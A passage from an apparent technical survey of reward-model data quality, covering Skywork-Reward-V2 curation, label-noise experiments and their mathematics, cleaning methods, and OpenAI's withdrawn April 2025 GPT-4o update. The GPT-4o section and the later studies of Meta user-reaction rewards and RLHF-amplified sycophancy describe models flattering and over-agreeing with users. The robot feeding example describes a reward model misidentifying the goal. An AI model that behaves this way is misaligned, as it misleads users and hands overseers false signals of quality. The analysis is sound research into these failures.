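Liu and colleagues limited most ablations to the first round because repeating the whole pipeline would have taken too long. But the first round may not be typical. It accounts for 3 of the 8 points that human-guided curation gained over eight rounds, while the next three rounds together added only 1 point. A method that helps a weak reward model may help a stronger one less, or it may help more if the remaining errors are harder to find.

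The comparison without human guidance does cover all eight rounds. By the end, human guidance added 4.8 points without flipping and 8.5 with it. This is good evidence that human guidance matters throughout stage one, but it does not show which part of the guidance matters in the later rounds. The team did not repeat the comparison for stage two, which supplied most of the data.

The error-driven search has the least support. No experiment compares searching for pairs that resemble the model's errors with drawing the same number at random, so the benefit of the search is unknown. The first-round ablation of retrieval tested whether judges label better when they see similar human-labelled examples, and every version used the same randomly drawn pool of pairs.

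The small gain from judges alone may also be out of date. The early rounds used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the final stage added stronger models with web search. All the judges combined averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. A team starting in late 2026 with newer judges might gain far more than 0.1 points from judge-only curation.

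### Results after reinforcement learning

These ablations measure only benchmark accuracy. The paper also reports best-of-N results and one set of reinforcement-learning experiments. The table gives the policies' average scores on MT-Bench, WildBench (a collection of difficult user requests) and two versions of Arena-Hard.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.2 | 40.0 |
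| Earlier Skywork reward model, 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork reward model, 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| Developer's own instruction-tuned version | 40.2 | 51.2 |

The new reward models produced better policies than the old ones in both cases, even when the old model was much larger. But the prompts used to train the policies came from Skywork's own pool of preference data, so the new reward models had probably trained on similar prompts. Judge models grade all four benchmarks, and the experiment includes no test with fixed correct answers.

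None of the reward models in this comparison was trained on the uncurated version of the 40 million pairs. The experiment therefore supports Skywork-Reward-V2 as a whole but does not show how much of the policies' improvement came from curation. Benchmark accuracy cannot settle this, because Malik and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reward model does not always produce the best policy.

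### HelpSteer3-Preference: specialists without language models

NVIDIA took nearly the opposite approach to labelling in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, with three to five people judging each pair. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, code to people with software engineering experience, and other languages to fluent speakers. Annotators could search the internet but could not use language models.

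For each pair, the team kept the three ratings that agreed most and discarded the pair if even those differed widely. Agreement among annotators in the final data is very high (0.89, where 1 is perfect), partly because of this filtering.

NVIDIA's dataset contains at least 120,000 individual judgements, so it probably took about as many human decisions as Skywork's. NVIDIA combined several judgements to make each label reliable, whereas Skywork used its labels to guide models in curating millions of other pairs. On RM-Bench, NVIDIA's best conventional reward model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 82.4, and Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 92.8. On JudgeBench, which tests whether models can recognise correct answers, NVIDIA's best score was 73.7 and Skywork's was 80.0. These results compare two complete projects with different base models, so they do not show which kind of human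 label is better.

NVIDIA's results also show that more human data does not always help. A reward model trained only on the 8,063 multilingual comparisons scored 82.4 on RM-Bench, while one trained on the whole dataset scored 78.5. The reward model trained on the English parts was much more easily misled by length. Its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8% when the wrong response was long instead of short, while the multilingual model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Yet the English model produced the better policy in reinforcement learning.

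### WorldPM: more votes help on some tests

Skywork's finding that uncurated data adds little does not hold for every source. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each pair, they took two answers to the same question and labeled the one with more net votes as chosen. No person or judge model checked the labels afterwards.

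The effect of adding data depended on the type of test. Models of all sizes became steadily better at spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers. On six objective tests, including mathematics, code and factual knowledge, the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none. No model improved on subjective tests, which used labels from Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4.

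The team's explanation is that style came to affect the models' scores less, while some of the test labels still favored it. Early in training, a model ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the chosen answer was the longer one, but only 57% when it was shorter. With more training, the second figure rose and the first stayed about the same. Correcting the test scores for length and formatting put the 72-billion-parameter model ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one. But even the corrected scores did not improve with more data, so style is not the whole explanation.

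WorldPM's votes may have been more useful than Skywork's uncurated labels because StackExchange readers often know the subject. The WorldPM team trained a separate model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites, and the StackExchange model scored 84.4 on the original RewardBench, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Skywork also reported a single average over objective and subjective benchmarks, which could hide improvement on some of them.

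Curating data may help where adding more of it did not help WorldPM. Skywork's best model trained on the 26 million pairs scored 77.3 on a test based on Chatbot Arena labels, compared with 64.2 for the previous best open model. WorldPM had stopped improving on labels from the same source, but the projects differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in results to curation alone.

### Skywork-Reward-V2 in late 2026

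The 8-billion-parameter model remains a common reference point. *PoEM* (September 2026) used it as the target reward in reinforcement-learning experiments. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (June 2026), a Skywork reward model had the highest average on three general benchmarks, at 90.3. A judge that scores responses against written criteria averaged 87.2 but beat Skywork 81.9 to 64.1 on precise instruction following. Skywork led by an even wider margin on safety, for which it had dedicated training data.

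The model does less well on tasks that its training data barely covers. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on long research reports written by AI systems. Skywork's model averaged 61.6, while the best judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 78.9. The benchmark's correct answers were based on scores from other judge models, including a larger Gemini model, and this may have favoured judge models over conventional reward models. PhD-level annotators removed only cases where they completely disagreed with those scores.

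*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested Skywork's model on judging responses that may draw on stored information about the user. The model agreed with people on 52.9% of 291 comparisons, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 55.0%. When the model could see the stored information, it preferred the response that used it 81.1% of the time, compared with 45.0% for people. Hiding the information from the model reduced that share to 19.6% and raised its agreement with people to 58.8%.

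## What happens when labels are wrong at random

By a rough estimate, two in five of the labels Skywork gathered contradicted human judgement, and adding them to the training data helped little. The results of two experiments from 2024 seem to conflict on how much harm such errors do. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found that reward models kept most of their accuracy when 30% of the labels were reversed, and called its datasets "extremely noise invariant". *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) found that 10 more percentage points of label noise could lower a fine-tuned policy's win rate by 30 percentage points.

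### Two experiments with reversed labels

Shen and colleagues reversed a random share of the labels in four public datasets, then trained reward models on the data. The table shows how much of its best accuracy on held-out pairs each model kept when 30% of the labels were reversed. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset.

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | PKU-SafeRLHF |
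|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that noise has no effect until it reaches 30 to 40%. A model that keeps nine-tenths of a peak accuracy of 75% is accurate 67.5% of the time. Since guessing would be right 50% of the time, the model has lost 30% of its improvement over guessing.

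Gao and colleagues measured the policy instead. They used T5-Large, an older model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer users in dialogue. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped at random into four pairs. A reward model with 11 billion parameters labelled the pairs, and the team then added errors in one of three ways:

- Random noise reverses every label with the same probability.
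- Stochastic noise draws each label with a probability that depends on the reward gap, as in the Bradley-Terry model, so most errors fall on close pairs.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each reward before comparing them, which imitates an imperfect judge model.

The policy then trained on the pairs with DPO, and the same 11-billion-parameter model compared its responses with the starting policy's. Each 10-point increase in noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The win rate was still above 50% at 45% noise, and fell below 50% only when the labels were completely random. At the same noise rate, the three kinds of noise did about the same harm.

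The results of the two experiments therefore agree more than their conclusions do. The steep losses occur above 40% noise, but Shen and colleagues report their figures at 30%. The rest of the difference comes from what each team measured, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while fine-tuning also depends on how much higher it scores.

### How the ranking survives while the signal weakens

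Suppose the intended judge prefers response A with probability $p$, and each label is reversed with probability $e$. The recorded label favours A if the judge prefers A and no reversal happens, or if the judge prefers B and a reversal happens:

$$\tilde p = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)\,p + e .$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, the right-hand side keeps its sign, so the response that wins more often under clean labels also does under noisy ones. With enough data, a reward model will rank the pair correctly. But every probability moves towards 0.5, and no pair can have a recorded preference above $1-e$.

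Suppose one response is preferred with probability $p = 0.9$, and each label is flipped at random with probability $e = 0.2$. The recorded preference probability is then 0.74, and the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model, which equals the log-odds, falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Random flips shrink the preference probability's distance from 0.5 by the factor $1-2e$, but near a tie the variance of a single label stays close to 0.25. Estimating a near-tied preference with the same precision therefore takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels, or about 2.8 times as many at 20% noise.

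| Noise $e$ | Recorded preference when $p = 0.9$ | Reward gap | Labels needed near a tie, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 100 |

The last column also suggests why the losses in Gao and colleagues' experiment became steep above 40%. A dataset that is still large enough after a sixfold loss of information may be far too small after a 25-fold loss. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) derives the same factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$ for DPO and two related methods. It also shows that noise does less harm when the model's internal features clearly separate the two kinds of example. In the paper's tests of Llama-3.1-8B on two datasets, accuracy remained stable at higher noise rates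 on the better-separated one.

Shen and colleagues observed the shrinkage directly. As they reversed more labels, the reward models' predicted probabilities gathered around 0.5. On UltraFeedback, the calibration error (the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% reversed. The error fell because the original model was overconfident and noise happened to push its predictions toward 0.5, so the drop does not mean that noise improved the model.

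A smaller reward gap also changes the policy less. At $\beta = 0.5$, the value Gao and colleagues used, the exact solution from the background section multiplies the odds of the better response by 81 when the gap is 2.20, but only by about 8 when it is 1.05. A larger $\beta$ would shrink the change further, which fits their finding that a stronger penalty for drift did not help and sometimes did harm.

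### Newer tests of the same pattern

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed between 0 and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and measured accuracy, reward gaps and their effect on response selection. With 10% of labels reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The average reward gap halved with 16% of labels reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula predicts halving in a similar range, at 19% for a gap of 2.20 and 25% for a very small gap.

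Each reward model then chose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and the model trained on the original labels scored the choices. The benefit of this selection shrank as noise increased and disappeared at 50%. When the true differences between scores are small, random errors decide the winner more often. Smaller gaps alone would not have this effect, because halving every score leaves the winner unchanged. Even the model trained on random labels gave its choices higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so its own scores did not reveal the problem. Its scores also correlated more strongly with response length (0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels).

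Newer policies seem to tolerate noise better than T5-Large did. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs. Reversing 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 84.5% to 79.6% on HH-RLHF and from 60.3% to 55.5% on UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's responses with reference responses, not with those from the policy before DPO, so some of the 79.6% may come from the earlier supervised fine-tuning.

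The paper also proves that a reward that ranks every response correctly is enough for training to improve on the starting policy. The theorem does not specify the size of the improvement, so it is compatible with the large losses at high noise.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a Bradley-Terry model to simulate noisy labels, which reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Performance followed the trend seen with noiseless labels, though less closely. The underlying theory predicts that the trend appears only with more comparisons than noiseless labels require.

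### Errors gather on close pairs

Human error rates vary from pair to pair. In one HH-RLHF prompt, the user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests them, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. Few people would choose between these consistently, but nearly everyone would prefer a refusal to a response that gives out a singer's home address.

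Both examples come from Wang, Zheng and colleagues' *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), an early attempt to find the bad labels in this dataset. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders and averaged the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher on average even after training on those labels. GPT-4 then relabelled the validation pairs. Its labels matched the originals for 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps, 54% of those with gaps near zero and 96% of the 500 with the highest.

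Much of what counts as noise in these experiments is therefore expected, and the Bradley-Terry loss already allows for it. When the stochastic noise in Gao and colleagues' experiment follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, their settings imply a noise rate of about 21% for summaries and 29% for dialogue.

Other disagreement is legitimate but does not fit the model. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the reasons annotators disagree into ten categories. Most disagreements came from causes such as an underspecified task or a difference in response style. If a prompt asks for "a summary" without specifying a length, one person may want a sentence and another a page, and neither has made a mistake.

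People may also hold these preferences weakly. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 participants chose between pairs of responses and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they didn't notice 91% of the time. The 91% is not an error rate for labels, because an ordinary project records the label before any such swap. But the participants agreed with HH-RLHF's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, less than the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators.

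Studies disagree about whether errors on close pairs do more harm than errors on obvious ones. Wu found that reversing 30% of the labels left the signal largely intact when the reversed pairs had the widest reward gaps, but nearly destroyed it when they had the narrowest. This is surprising because the label on a near-tie is close to random, so reversing it should change little. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between noise concentrated on close pairs and noise spread evenly. Wang and colleagues improved their reward models by reversing the labels on the HH-RLHF pairs with the smallest gaps. Wu's result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

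### Estimated noise in public datasets

In May 2026, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, published noise estimates for five datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
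| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The estimates come from Cleanlab, a program that flags samples whose labels look improbable given a classifier's predictions. The noise rate is the share of samples it flags. Each sample is a single response to a prompt, not a pair, so HH-RLHF has about twice as many samples (321,600) as pairs. The figures are therefore not shares of reversed labels, which makes them unsuitable as values of $e$ in the formula above.

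The difference matters most for the last two datasets, where a classifier that sees a poor chosen response without its partner may flag it even though the label is right. The first three datasets rate individual responses, which are easier to check this way. This may explain part of the large gap between the two groups. For HH-RLHF, the 25% estimate from Wang and colleagues' reward models is more relevant because it is based on comparing the two responses in each pair, though reward models make mistakes too.

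### Removing or reversing suspect labels

In 2024, Wang and colleagues had good results with reversing labels. Reward models trained only on the tenth of HH-RLHF with the lowest gaps, or only on the next tenth, did worse than guessing. Reversing the labels made both groups useful. Reinforcement learning with the team's improved reward models was more stable, and GPT-4 judged the resulting policies clearly better on harmful prompts, with a smaller gain on ordinary ones. The standard reward model still scored best on the original validation set, because that set contained the same kinds of error. A developer who tests on uncleaned labels may therefore reject a method that works.

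A broader comparison, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), favours removal. It tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, training Llama-3-8B with DPO on each version. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave the policies' responses. The "majority" rows concern pairs where most of six public reward models disagreed with the label.

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
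|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority, pairs removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority, labels reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o disagrees, pairs removed | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees, labels reversed | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing labels by majority vote scored highest of all 13 methods on every dataset. Reversing the same labels scored lower each time, and on three datasets it was worse than no cleaning. Removing a correct label loses one piece of evidence, but reversing it also adds a false one, so reversal needs a much more accurate filter. Skywork's human-guided filter was accurate enough, but its older reward models were not.

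The scores came from a reward model, which may have favored policies trained on pairs chosen to agree with other reward models. The PKU-SafeRLHF results also look unstable. Removing only the pairs on which all six models disagreed with the label gave a score of 3.27, but the majority rule, which removed those pairs and others, gave 8.48.

Some filters ignore the label and remove close pairs. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs on which their labelling model was confident about the winner. A confidence threshold of 80% removed more than half of the data but improved the policy under stochastic and Gaussian noise, which mostly affect close pairs. Filtering did not help against random noise, because reversed labels were as common among the remaining pairs as in the full dataset. A threshold of 99% left too little data, and performance fell.

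Pan and colleagues build the filter into training. Their method compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar responses and drops the worst-fitting labels, ideally a share equal to the noise rate. With 20% of HelpSteer's labels reversed, the mean squared error was 0.083 with ordinary training and 0.063 with their method. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B against the resulting reward model raised its safety score from 0.727 to 0.745 on one set of jailbreak prompts, from 0.217 to 0.268 on another and from 0.658 to 0.684 on a third. The method assumes that similar responses deserve similar labels, which is least likely to hold when a small factual difference decides which response is better.

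### When a filter discards the corrections

When a label contradicts the reward model, either the label is wrong or it corrects a mistake by the model. A filter based on disagreement removes both kinds of label. Suppose that on easy pairs the model is right 95% of the time, the labels are right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They then disagree on 14% of pairs, and the label is wrong in about two-thirds of those, so removing these pairs makes sense.

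Suppose that on hard pairs the filter is right 65% of the time and the labels are right 75% of the time. They disagree on 42.5% of pairs, and the label is right in 62% of those cases. Removing those pairs raises the accuracy of the remaining labels from 75% to 85%. But every remaining label agrees with the filter, so wherever the filter is wrong, the remaining labels are wrong too. A reward model trained on this data can learn the filter's mistakes, and the data contains no labels that contradict them.

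Removing close pairs has a different drawback, because these pairs show the distinctions that matter when all the candidates are good. Many of the selection rules in earlier sections direct the labelling budget to them for labelling. A model trained only on obvious pairs can also learn the wrong thing. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the tenth of HH-RLHF with the widest gaps, the training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the validation loss rose, and they concluded that the model had learned surface patterns.

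Filtering is therefore safest when the filter is more accurate than the labels on the pairs being filtered. A developer can check this by having people relabel separate samples of the easy and hard pairs that the filter discarded. If most of the discarded labels on hard pairs were right, buying new labels for those pairs is better than dropping them.

### Softened labels and corrected losses

Softened labels keep every pair but limit how certain the model can become. With a softening of $\alpha$, the loss for a predicted preference $p$ is

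$$-(1-\alpha)\log p - \alpha\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 1-\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of 0.1 therefore aims for a probability of 0.9, or a reward gap of 2.20, instead of pushing the two scores apart without limit.

Another method corrects the loss for a known noise rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_c, y_r) - e\,\mathcal{L}(y_r, y_c)}{1-2e},$$

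where the second term is the loss with the label reversed. Averaged over random reversals, this equals the loss on clean labels. But the weights on the two terms are 1.33 and −0.33 at 20% noise, and 3 and −2 at 40%, so chance variation in a finite dataset grows as the noise does. The correction removes the systematic shrinkage without restoring the lost information.

Nishimori and colleagues tested both ideas against plain DPO and a sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{z})$, where $z$ is the labelled winner's implicit reward minus the loser's.

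| Method | HH-RLHF, no added noise | HH-RLHF, 40% noise | UltraFeedback, no added noise | UltraFeedback, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Softened labels | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| Corrected loss, given the true noise rate | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

Neither softening nor correction improved on DPO by more than 0.1 points. The sigmoid loss did better because its values for a label and its reverse add up to 1. Random reversals therefore multiply the difference in expected loss between any two policies by $1-2e$ without changing which policy is best. The loss also levels off for badly misranked pairs, so one wrong label cannot dominate training, but a correct label on such a pair also has little effect. With no added noise, the sigmoid loss already led DPO by about half as much as it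 did at 40% noise. The proof assumes that every pair has the same chance of error, which Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

Wang and colleagues had gotten better results with softened labels in 2024. They softened only the labels that looked doubtful based on their ten reward models' scores, and they also used a larger target gap for clear preferences. Softening every label equally gives the model no information about which labels are less reliable.

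### Graded and repeated labels

Annotators can supply that information themselves by rating how much better one response is. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models on seven-level labels, from −3 (much worse) through 0 (about equal) to 3 (much better). Their method divides the range of reward gaps into seven intervals and learns the boundaries from the data. A label of 1 pulls the gap towards a small positive value, while a label of 3 pulls it higher. Earlier methods set these targets by hand.

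With Llama-3.1-8B and the HelpSteer2 dataset, graded labels reduced errors on the original RewardBench from 433 to 282. The average gap on the remaining errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50, but this drop is hard to interpret because the method also penalises large boundaries, which may compress all the rewards. An error of 0.50 could be as serious as one of 3.83 if the gaps on correctly ranked pairs shrank as much. The method had a higher RewardBench average than all three simpler ways of using graded labels in three of six combinations of model and dataset.

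Shifting labels by one level did little harm, even when every label was shifted. Such a shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. Replacing labels with random levels did more harm, though the reward models still learned with half of the labels replaced. A random level reverses the original preference three times in seven, so replacing half of the labels reverses only about 21% of the preferences.

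Labelling the same pair several times reduces errors. If three annotators each err 20% of the time, independently, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. But by the $(1-2e)^2$ rule, three single labels on different close pairs carry about 1.7 times as much information as one majority vote. For training data, labelling new pairs is therefore usually better if suitable responses already exist. Repeated labelling makes more sense for a test set, where a wrong label distorts every later comparison, and for a sample of training pairs, where it shows how noisy the labels are.

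Collecting more labels for the same pair does not help when all the annotators share a bias, and a majority vote can hide legitimate disagreement. If five of nine annotators prefer a brief answer and four prefer a detailed one, the majority label records only that the brief answer won. Training on all nine votes would give a target probability of 0.56, close to a tie. That is accurate for the group, but most of the annotators clearly prefer one answer.

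## What happens when labels are biased: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, some for personal advice. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Unlike random label errors, a shared tendency to reward agreement does not average out over many ratings.

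### From training to withdrawal

The public record consists mainly of two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The company often tests small training changes separately before combining them into one update. This update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, including changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT stores about a user) and fresher data.

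Unlike the preference labels in earlier sections, a thumbs-up rates a single response without comparing it to another. OpenAI has not said how it converted the ratings into a reward or how much weight it gave them.

Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good for the combined model. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model, those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some worried more about its tone and style. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results and later described that decision as the wrong call.

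OpenAI's A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this problem because their usual measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and also receive better ratings.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

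OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give hands-on testing more weight and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early test phase for users and fuller announcements of small updates. Most of these changes would help OpenAI catch a bad model before release. The promise most directly related to the training signal, made in the first post, was to revise how OpenAI collects and uses feedback to favour users' long-term satisfaction.

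### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI established that the updated model was more sycophantic, that its training included the new reward signal and that the release checks had missed the problem. It was less sure of the cause. In its first post, OpenAI stated plainly that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, but three days later it called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

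An example with invented numbers shows how a new signal could have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering response 0.2 points lower than a plain one, while the thumbs signal scores it 1 point higher. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the total weight, the flattering response scores 0.08 lower overall. At 20%, it scores 0.04 higher, so training starts to favour flattery.

To find the cause, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the update that each left out one change, then measure their sycophancy. Neither post reports such a test. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later evidence makes memory a more plausible contributor. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question raised, by an average of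 7 percentage points, the rate at which 14 models, including GPT-4o, wrongly agreed with the user. The profiles were synthetic, so the effect of real memories may differ.

### Meta's tests of user reactions

A Meta experiment isolates the effect of a similar signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million chatbot responses to predict which would receive a heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, which users give to only about 0.1% of responses. The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight of this reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3.

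In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, Love reactions rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The model's tone became more bubbly, and too much optimisation led it to end responses with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, but their test shows that optimising for a user signal can raise that signal while other measures of quality get worse.

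The timing of reactions explains part of this. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chat models in use at Meta, people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. They rarely give one to an early clarifying question, even one that made the final answer possible. A reward model trained on these ratings therefore gives higher scores to flattering endings and long answers. After a failed experiment, the team stopped using such models as a direct reward and kept them only as one of several scores for ranking sampled responses.

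### Why more labels do not remove a bias

Suppose raters prefer the response that agrees with the user in 60% of pairs that are otherwise equal. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a reward gap of

$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.41 ,$$

although the correct gap is zero. With 100 labels, the 95% margin of error runs from about 0 to 0.8, so the reward model might learn almost no bias. With 10,000 labels, it runs from 0.37 to 0.45. The extra labels make the reward model surer of the wrong value. Ensemble disagreement gives no warning either, because every member learns the same gap.

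The policy can then become far more biased than the raters. In the exact solution from the background section, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing response by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, which is 1.5 when $\beta = 1$. If each round of training starts from the latest policy and uses the same reward, the odds grow 1.5-fold each time. The table shows the share of responses that agree with the user, for three starting policies.

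| Rounds of training | Starting at 50% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 69% | 36% | 2% |
| 5 | 88% | 65% | 7% |
| 10 | 98% | 94% | 37% |

A single round with a $\beta$ of 0.1 has the same effect as ten rounds with a $\beta$ of 1. Best-of-N sampling can amplify the bias even faster, because the size of the gap doesn't matter. If half of a policy's responses agree with the user and the responses are otherwise equal, best-of-4 picks an agreeing response 94% of the time, even with a gap of 0.01.

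Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. If a share $p$ of the starting policy's responses agree with the user, training changes that share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0} ,$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting responses. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the policy almost always corrects the user, which is why the last column of the table rises slowly at first.

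Training can make a model agree more often even when agreeing responses have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. The average reward of the agreeing responses is then 0.09 below that of a correction. With $\beta = 1$, training still raises the share of agreement from 50% to 57%, because it makes the absurd responses rare and the other agreeing responses more common.

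Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions that include a user's mistaken guess, such as whether muscle can turn into fat. For each question, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. Best-of-N sampling made a policy more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. The reward models were fairly small (0.4 to 7 billion parameters). Some of the gap in scores may reflect style, since the model had different instructions for each kind of response.

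Bias can arise even when every label is correct. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons labelled according to the true reward. In one task, a robot had to feed a patient with a spoon. Nearly all the examples showed the spoon approaching from the front, so the reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. It ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly, but the robot trained on it moved the spoon past the patient's head and succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. More comparisons of the same kind would not have fixed this, because they would also have lacked examples of the spoon going too far.

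### How strongly preference data reward agreement

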